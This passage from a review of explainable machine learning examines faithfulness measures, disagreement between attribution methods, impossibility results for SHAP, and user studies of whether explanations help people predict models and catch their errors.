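| Word named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only that word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
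| "casino" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "bonus" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Bonus" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because "poker" makes up for the loss of "casino". "Casino" is better by sufficiency, because it produces more of the score by itself.

Another measure, infidelity, tests the numbers in a feature attribution. The researcher makes random changes *I* to the features, uses the attributions φ to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors:

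infidelity = average of (Σⱼ φⱼ*I*ⱼ − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so they argue that the choice of measure has to depend on what the explanation is for.

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which has to state the principal reasons accurately. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would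 lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. A model might apply a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter.

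Researchers often compare an explanation with a random one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests SHAP-based attributions on 30 series of sales figures. Hiding the inputs in order of their attributed importance damaged the forecasts much faster than hiding them in random order (mean gap 0.217), and revealing them in order of importance restored the forecasts faster (mean gap 0.271). This is good evidence that the attributions contain information about the model, but an explanation can be much better than random and still include several wrong features. Earlier work also found that the results of such tests depend on how the inputs are altered, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) alters images in two different ways.

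### Must a simple explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation misdescribes the model on some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong cannot trust it or the black box.

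The argument is sound for a surrogate model. Even the 327-node tree that Martens and Provost fitted to a web-page classifier classified 13% of pages differently from the original. A user can check whether the two models differ on a particular page by running both on it. But if their outputs match, the tree may still have used different words from the classifier.

Rudin considers it a more important problem than errors in output that an explanation can use different features from the model it explains. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting rearrest, with race among the features, and then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. In the data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through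 these correlations. Anyone able to submit the same record to COMPAS twice, changing only the person's race, could have tested this directly.

One reply to Rudin is that a summary can be correct without describing the whole model. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median. A country's median income omits nearly everything about its incomes, but it isn't wrong. Similarly, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations each reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, as do error rates and measures of fairness.

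On this view, an explanation is useful only if it is clear which question it answers. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactuals meet this condition, because they describe what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. They think feature attributions do not, because the question "which features are important?" is vague and different methods turn it into different calculations with different results.

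This reply holds only as long as the reader sticks to the narrow question. For example, a flat partial dependence curve can be correct as an average and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the model ignores the feature. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' position.

How much Rudin's objection matters therefore depends on what the user needs to know. A developer can reliably find out with a few probes whether a feature reaches the model, but a defendant can't get the full basis of a risk score from any summary. Bordt and colleagues note that even with a readable additive model, people can't tell from reading it whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, and would have to measure that separately.

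### When methods disagree about one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen them conflict. One interviewee described a loan denial where a bankruptcy was a reason for the denial according to one method and a reason against it according to another. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared, so they said methods conflicted when they gave different top features, ranked the features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

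The researchers then measured how often this happens by comparing LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, the rates at which the score changes with each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values and increased LIME's sample until its results settled, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

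Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank under both methods. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. In about a third of their answers, they preferred one method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report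 that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is only 12 of 14 people.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky because a fault in a model often looks implausible. An analyst who dismissed any explanation in which asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia would have dismissed the correct one. To test what happens when expectations are wrong, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removed the feature that people would most expect to matter and retrained the model. An ordinary language model's explanations scored 0.74 for faithfulness on the original model and 0.60 on the retrained one, although they were just as fluent. A random explanation would score 0.5. TalkToModel, which calculates its explanations from the model's outputs, scored 0.65 both times. The language model's better score on the original apparently came in part from general knowledge of the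 subject.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises that a conflict between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they often calculate different things. For a patient with average glucose, a linear model's Shapley value for glucose is zero, but its gradient with respect to glucose is not. Both are correct, since the gradient describes how the prediction changes with glucose and the Shapley value reflects how far the patient's glucose is from the average.

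Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as evidence that a result is not an artifact of one technique, but this evidence is weak when the methods share an assumption, such as that features vary independently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduces a way of training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This produces a different model, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

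A better test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) did this with an explainable boosting machine trained on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. It compared the model's exact ranking of features over the whole data set with the rankings from Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means a method puts 90% of feature pairs in the right order. Additive models like this one are among the easiest to explain, so a method that does well on this test may still do worse on single predictions of more complex models.

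### What a Shapley value cannot tell you

A positive SHAP value for income does not reliably show that a higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the number it would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

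The problem appears even in a model whose only feature is glucose. Suppose a patient has a score of 0.5, which would rise if their glucose rose slightly. Because the method is complete, glucose's attribution must equal the patient's score minus the average score. If the average is 0.3, glucose gets +0.2. Suppose the model is then changed to give higher scores to people whose glucose is very different from this patient's, which raises the average to 0.7. Glucose now gets −0.2, even though the model behaves exactly as before near the patient.

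The theorem generalises this. Choose any behaviour of the model near a case, such as rising or falling with income, and any number. Some model behaves that way and also receives that number from every complete and linear method. The number alone therefore cannot separate rising models from falling ones. In terms of a test, for the least favourable models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

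The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the case being explained, and that the cases used for the average include some outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the possible models can combine any local behaviour with straight-line segments elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

A theorem about worst-case models does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed this by studying the simple models *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a bell curve. When *x* = 1 and the baseline falls within a certain range, SHAP's attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models.

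They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tabular data and three of images. For each feature of a case, they ran the model on 20 copies of the case with that feature raised or lowered by up to a tenth of its range, then checked whether the attributions matched the model's scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, which analysts often explain with SHAP, so we can't tell from them how well SHAP explains those models.

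The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though it can fail for other reasons. The most dependable solution is to test the model directly, by changing the feature and reading the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries a user needs to test whether features affect the score, assuming the score cannot change faster than the inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries give at least a 92% chance of detecting this if there is one feature. If ten features can change together, as with ten pixels of a watermark, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Probing one feature at a time, as an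 individual conditional expectation curve does, therefore takes few queries, but probing combinations takes many.

None of this makes SHAP values incorrect. The mistake is to read them as forecasts of what would happen if a feature changed.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. An explanation method must then change its ranking between the models, rank the features wrongly for one of them, or leave the features tied. Caraker and colleagues checked their proof that these are the only options with the proof assistant Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

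Each ranking may still describe its own model correctly. But a bank that retrained its model could give a different main reason for refusing the same application. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models. This makes the ranking stable, but the average describes the group of models and may be wrong about the one the bank uses.

### Scores for people who cannot exist

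Explanation methods and the tests of their faithfulness often depend on inputs unlike any real case. For example, deleting most of the words from a review leaves text nobody would write. If the model's score then falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to a strange input.

Such inputs can change an explanation even when they don't affect any real prediction. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are men, and a model gives a risk of 0.5 to anyone who is pregnant and 0 to everyone else. A second model differs only in giving 0 to pregnant men, so the two models agree on every patient the hospital will ever see. To calculate Shapley values, software that treats the features as independent combines "pregnant" with the sex recorded for other patients, so half of these combinations are pregnant men. For a pregnant woman, it gives sex a value of 0 in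 the first model and 0.125 in the second.

The software describes both models correctly, because they do treat pregnant men differently. But a doctor would wrongly conclude that the second model gives women a higher risk than men in similar circumstances. No accuracy test on patients could distinguish the models, and training does nothing to make a model's predictions sensible for cases like pregnant men. An analyst who probes a model should therefore check whether the data contain anyone similar to the simulated case. If they don't, the score is still correct about the model but is little guide to how it treats real people.

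### Can outsiders check an explanation?

A company that owns a model can test an explanation by running the model on as many cases as it likes, but a rejected applicant usually sees only a decision and a reason. People can manipulate explanations, so an applicant may not want to rely on the company's assurance that the explanation is correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked whether applicants could check the explanations by pooling the decisions and reasons they had received.

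In their framework, the outsiders have a random sample of people, with the model's decision and explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the model there. The outsiders want to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit, which requires several people in the same region. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 will probably include nobody else from that region.

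The amount of data needed to check the explanations grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no method of checking can manage with much less data in the worst case, and that one method comes close to this limit. They also argue that λ is tiny for many explanations of complex data. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

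These results don't cover SHAP, whose values don't correspond to a region or a simple rule. For tables with few features, some methods choose large regions, which outsiders may be able to check. Passing the check wouldn't be enough to make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can match the model's outputs and still mislead in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations of complex models requires an auditor with more access to the model. Even being able to choose which cases to submit would help, because the auditor could create as many cases as necessary inside a region instead of waiting for them to appear. The number of queries needed then depends mainly on how complicated the model is. *The Query Channel* (2026) studies a nearly linear setting in which only *k* of *d* features matter, and shows that the number of queries needed to identify them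 has a lower bound proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*). If two features matter, increasing the total number of features from 12 to 120 only slightly more than doubles this bound.

Guarantees for more complicated models require far more samples. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, finds an explanation within a chosen error of the best one available. Its experiments used one-hundredth of the samples that the theory requires. An auditor who creates test cases also needs data about the people the model scores, to make sure the cases resemble real applicants.

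## Do explanations help people predict a model and find its faults?

Researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations help people predict a model's output for a new case and notice when something is wrong with the model. The case studies of Prospector and the What-If Tool had no comparison group, but most of these experiments either have one or test the same people with and without explanations.

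### Measuring simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on a given input. To find out how much explanations improve it, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, subtracted one accuracy from another:

change in simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Accuracy here is the share of a person's guesses that match the model's output, whether or not the model is right. Someone who guesses 14 of 20 outputs correctly without explanations and 16 with them improves by 10 percentage points.

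The test has two versions. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that case. For example, a model might predict a high income for a 45-year-old manager, and the participant must decide whether it would still predict a high income if the manager worked half as many hours.

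A badly designed test can give a useless explanation a high score. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so if people are asked to predict the model's output on the same case that the explanation covers, they can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explanation and testing. People also learn from examples without any explanation, so the baseline has to include the same examples.

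People may also guess the true answer instead of the model's output. If a model is 83% accurate, someone who ignores it and always gives the true answer will match it 83% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, which reduces the score for this strategy to 50%. They also made people answer every question, because otherwise a method whose explanations apply to only a few cases could look better than it is.

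Some researchers run these tests with language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can make predictions without using the explanations. For example, a language model that can judge whether a film review is positive may predict a review classifier's output from the review alone. Its success would then not show what a person would learn from the explanation.

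### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took the test again with a different method and data set. After exclusions, the study had 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. Another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 83% accuracy.

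Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that ended with a different prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar known case. The composite combined all four.

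In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

The table shows accuracy before explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The last two columns contain the same responses as the first two, grouped by type of test instead of by data set.

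| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only those for LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if no method worked, so either result could be a false positive. The experiment was also too small to rule out useful effects. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 20 points for LIME on income records and from about −7 to 15 points for the composite on film reviews.

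No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for all of the 11-point improvement with LIME, because people who used the composite or the prototypes on the same records had just as much practice and hardly improved.

The prototype method replaces the black box with a neural network that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. The new network's accuracy was 80.6% on the reviews, against 80.9% for the original, and 81.9% on the income records, against 83.5%. One of the two apparent successes therefore came from changing the model, which lowered accuracy by up to 1.6 points.

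Hase and Bansal describe a film review for which explanations failed to help people predict a network's rating. The network rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and people had to predict its rating after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The new rating was negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct. LIME had listed five words, three of which changed, but each had a weight below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, so nothing suggested that replacing them would matter. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating, which didn't help once the word was gone. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish the features that are sufficient for a prediction from those that are necessary for it.

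They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings on both data sets, although the composite improved accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. On the film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings therefore could not replace the test, although a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy is possible.

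### LIME and SHAP among data scientists

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science, assigning 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP. Three-quarters of the participants had never used such methods.

The model was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices with 93% accuracy. In a trial run, people relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanations. Jalali and colleagues therefore renamed the five features F1 to F5. This made the task less realistic, but people could no longer answer from general knowledge.

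Participants studied one home from each price class, along with an explanation of the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for two homes it had misclassified. They were right in 20 of 48 answers with LIME (42%) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34%). Random guessing among the three classes would be right 33% of the time. Two-thirds of the SHAP group could often name a home's true class but failed to predict the model's output for it.

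The researchers then added explanations of homes near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. These included misclassified homes and counterfactual examples. When people answered the same questions about the same two homes again, 65% of the LIME group's answers and 52% of the SHAP group's were correct. People plausibly need to see cases on both sides of a boundary to learn where it lies. But everyone received the extra examples, so the study cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of a second attempt.

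The participants' comments help explain the poor results. SHAP's charts used a different scale for each home, so a tiny contribution could appear as a long bar. LIME described the same feature with different ranges for different homes, such as "below 0.26" for one and "between 0.26 and 0.36" for another, although the model had put both homes in the same class. Participants also misjudged their own understanding. When Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which of two earlier tasks had been harder, 15 chose the first, but none of those 15 had answered the second correctly.

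The study had no group without explanations, so it compares LIME with SHAP but doesn't show that either is better than no explanation. The low scores in the first round are still concerning, because the participants had technical training and spent an hour on a model with only five features.

### Changing the inputs or seeing the workings

Krause, Perer and Bertini argued in 2016 that people can interpret a model by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with showing people how the model works.

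The researchers' linear model used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to sort graduate school applicants into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept. They trained it on 100 invented applicants that two of the researchers had classified by hand. They recruited 202 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and randomly assigned the rest to five groups.

One group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four used an interface that showed applicants and the model's decisions. In two of these groups, people could change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while the other two could only browse fixed examples. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute added to the total, with the cut-offs between the classes marked.

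Everyone then answered 12 questions. In these, they judged which of two changes would help an applicant more, how the model would classify an applicant, or which of three applicants had the best chance. Three questions concerned attributes with hidden names, such as "Unnamed Attribute 1", whose effects nobody could guess. Almost anyone would guess that better grades help, so a correct answer about grades might not show that a person had learned anything from the interface.

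| What people had | Average correct, out of 12 | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples and workings | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable inputs and workings | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Being able to change the inputs added about 1.6 correct answers on average, and seeing the workings added about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues report larger benefits of 2.06 and 1.09. Their figures match the group averages only if the people who saw just the list of attributes count as having fixed examples and hidden workings, which lowers the baseline.

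People who could change the inputs without seeing the model's workings got about one more answer right than people who saw the workings for fixed examples. Cheng and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison, but it is still the most direct support from these experiments for the 2016 argument, because people learned at least as much from inputs and outputs as from the model's internal sums.

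The same result might not hold for a complex model. In a linear model, ten extra points on a test add the same amount to every applicant's total, so a person can learn a lot from a few trials. In a random forest, those ten points could have a different effect for the next applicant. The groups with adjustable inputs also spent longer on the task. The description of the timing suggests that people still had the interface while they answered. If so, they could have looked up some answers by entering an applicant's details.

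Seeing how the model worked improved people's answers but did not make them feel they understood it better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made people more aware of the model's complexity. Neither feature changed how much people trusted the model. Several participants said they did not want a machine to make such a decision.

### A readable model and its mistakes

People should find it easy to predict a small model when they can see all of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tests whether seeing the whole model also helps people use it and notice when it is wrong. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood.

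In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had the help of a linear regression model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. For each model, one group could see the weights and the other saw only the predictions. The fifth group had no model.

The researchers chose the weights and the apartments so that the two regressions gave the same prediction for all but one apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. The groups therefore differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

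After practising on ten apartments, people worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers had invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so its price was much too high.

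| Model | Average error when guessing its predictions | Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

The people who saw the small model's weights were by far the best at predicting it. They also gave the highest estimate for the three-bathroom apartment, so they corrected the model's mistake the least. On average, people who could see either model's weights estimated about $125,000 more for the apartment than people who could not.

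That apartment had no real price, so no estimate of it was strictly right or wrong. The other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and the model overpriced it too. People who could see the weights estimated its price less accurately than people who could not, and the group without any model was the most accurate.

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the small model's weights followed it no more closely than people with the larger, hidden model. Their estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 in the first group and $151,000 in the second. All four groups with a model had average errors of $232,000 to $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one. They would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

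A second experiment, with 750 new participants, repeated the test with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same.

In the third experiment, 999 people gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and then revised them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

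weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the group with the small visible model followed its predictions no more closely than the group with the large hidden one. But this time, people who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

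The researchers suggested two possible reasons for the difference. First, visible weights may distract people from the apartment itself, unless they have already had to look at it carefully to estimate its price. Second, people in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's prediction while they wrote their own estimate. Those who knew the weights had guessed the model's excessive price most accurately, and may have kept their own estimates close to it. Those who couldn't see how the model worked had tended to assume, wrongly, that it would allow for the lack of space.

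The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of its 800 participants saw a message that an apartment might be an outlier. Without the message, people valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million if they could see the weights and $1.32 million if they could not. With the message, both groups valued it at $1.27 million. Since participants made no earlier guess, staying close to one cannot fully explain the gap between the groups. The gap disappeared when people saw the message, which fits the distraction explanation.

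### Do people need to see a model's internals?

These results suggest that people don't need to see a model's internals to predict it or catch its errors. Seeing the weights helped people predict the two-feature model, but with eight features, people who saw the weights were slightly worse at predicting the model than people who saw only its outputs. Eight weights are few for an interpretable model, and the pneumonia model in Caruana and colleagues' work had 56 terms.

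Cheng and colleagues found that showing people the workings of a model with 15 attributes helped them, so the benefit doesn't depend only on the number of features. Their chart showed how much each attribute contributed to one applicant's total, so people didn't have to do the multiplication themselves, as they did when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave them the weights.

The experiments are much weaker evidence against using readable models. Their participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to price a dozen apartments. A developer who reads a model before anyone uses it has a different task and more time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model this way when they designed the three-bathroom apartment, and they could see from the weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They also accept that policy makers may demand transparency when a model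 helps judges make decisions, to be sure that it doesn't rely on race.

The researchers made the models functionally identical, so the experiments cannot show whether a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy. The experiments also didn't include LIME, SHAP or any other post-hoc explanation. If a short list of weights can distract people from an odd apartment, a list of attributions might do the same, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

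Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's internals until they ask to see them. The fourth experiment directly supports the warning. The third is consistent with asking for estimates first, but it also differed from the first two in other ways. None of the experiments let participants choose when to see the internals, so they didn't test the last suggestion.

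### Finding a bias in house prices

Krause, Perer and Bertini called for user studies in 2016, and in 2018 they presented one as work in progress, *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*. They were concerned that methods such as LIME explain one case at a time. They point out that nobody can read an explanation for every case in a data set, and that a few explanations may give a misleading picture of the rest.

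One hundred people each examined two models that classified houses as high-priced or low-priced. The models were trained on different data sets and had accuracies of 82% and 88%. One data set contained a bias, and participants who noticed it wrote that larger houses had lower prices than smaller ones. Their comments also indicate that the model trained on this data was the more accurate one, so anyone who went by accuracy alone would have chosen the biased model.

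The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 25:

- a table of individual houses, without explanations;
- the same table, with an explanation of each prediction;
- histograms of many houses, without explanations;
- histograms that combined the explanations of many houses.

The histograms showed which values of each feature were common in a subset of the data, such as the houses that the model had wrongly classified as expensive. When explanations were included, people could also see how important each feature had been to the predictions, with the most important at the top.

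Participants rated each model on how much sense its predictions made, how accurate it was and how much they trusted it. They then chose the model they preferred and gave their reasons. The researchers counted how many people in each group noticed the bias and how many preferred the unbiased model.

Krause and colleagues concluded that combined explanations helped people detect the bias significantly more often than individual explanations, and that individual explanations "may hurt performance". Two comparisons of bias detection were significant (p = 0.036 and p = 0.031). Judging by the conclusions, one probably compared the two groups with explanations, and the other the tables with and without explanations. One comparison of preference for the unbiased model was significant (p = 0.048), and another was not (p = 0.098).

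With 25 people in a group, each person accounts for four percentage points, so different answers from one or two people could have moved any of these results across the significance threshold. A standard correction for four comparisons lowers that threshold to 0.0125, and none of the results would remain significant under it. The finding is worth testing again with more people, but it is weak evidence on its own.

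The conclusions also support explanations less strongly than they may seem to. People did better with combined explanations than with individual ones, but those with the plain table and no explanations appear to have found the bias about as often as those with histograms. Krause and colleagues note that they had chosen a task in which every group could find the bias, and they expect histograms to be more useful with larger data sets or subtler errors. That is plausible, since a table of 100,000 houses is too long to read, but the experiment didn't test it.

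A quarter of the people who noticed the bias did not change which model they preferred. One felt "drawn to trusting the model which was more accurate", although this didn't entirely make sense to them. Another decided that the data were more trustworthy than common sense. Krause and colleagues concluded that people trust accuracy too much. In the emergency department, the same reasoning would have favoured the model that relied on leaked diagnoses.

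Combining explanations can also hide information. Software often measures a feature's importance by averaging the size of its attributions over all the cases, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. If floor area adds 0.3 to the score of half the houses and subtracts 0.3 from the rest, its average importance is 0.3, the same as for a feature that adds 0.3 to every house's score. *Summarize with Caution* (Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2022) argues that such averages may not always be appropriate. A histogram keeps more of the detail because it shows which values occur in which group of predictions.

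Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that even data scientists over-trusted and misused both additive models and SHAP in a study by Kaur and colleagues. Since an additive model's charts describe it exactly, errors in post-hoc explanations cannot be the only reason for this over-trust and misuse.

### Which charts do people understand?

Most software offers several ways to draw the same SHAP values. A bar chart has one bar per feature. A waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and places the bars end to end, so the last one ends at the prediction for the case. A force plot puts the positive contributions on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other.

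In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) expected the two more elaborate charts to help people because these charts show how the contributions add up. They tested this in two experiments with 546 people in total, using boosted trees that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. In the main design, each person saw two of the three kinds of chart, one for each of two houses, in varying order. For each chart, they answered questions about which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and how the contributions added up.

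People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though some of the questions were about the property that waterfall plots emphasise. They seemed to do worse with force plots. The results did not depend on people's cognitive skills, their familiarity with charts or their experience with AI. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler.

This study had many more participants than Jalali and colleagues' 46, so it is better evidence about reading SHAP charts. But it measures a narrower skill than predicting what the model will do. Someone can read correctly that the number of rooms added $5,000 to a predicted price without knowing what the model would predict for a house with one more room.

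In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues used biased models to compare six kinds of chart by how well people understood the charts, how much bias they perceived and how much they trusted the model. LIME's chart ranked first for comprehension and fifth for trust, while ceteris paribus profiles (also called individual conditional expectation curves) ranked fifth for comprehension and first for trust.

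Overall, charts that people understood better tended to leave them with less trust in the model. The ranking by perceived bias was the exact reverse of the ranking by trust, with SHAP's force plot first for perceived bias and last for trust. People who notice that a model is biased have good reason to trust it less.

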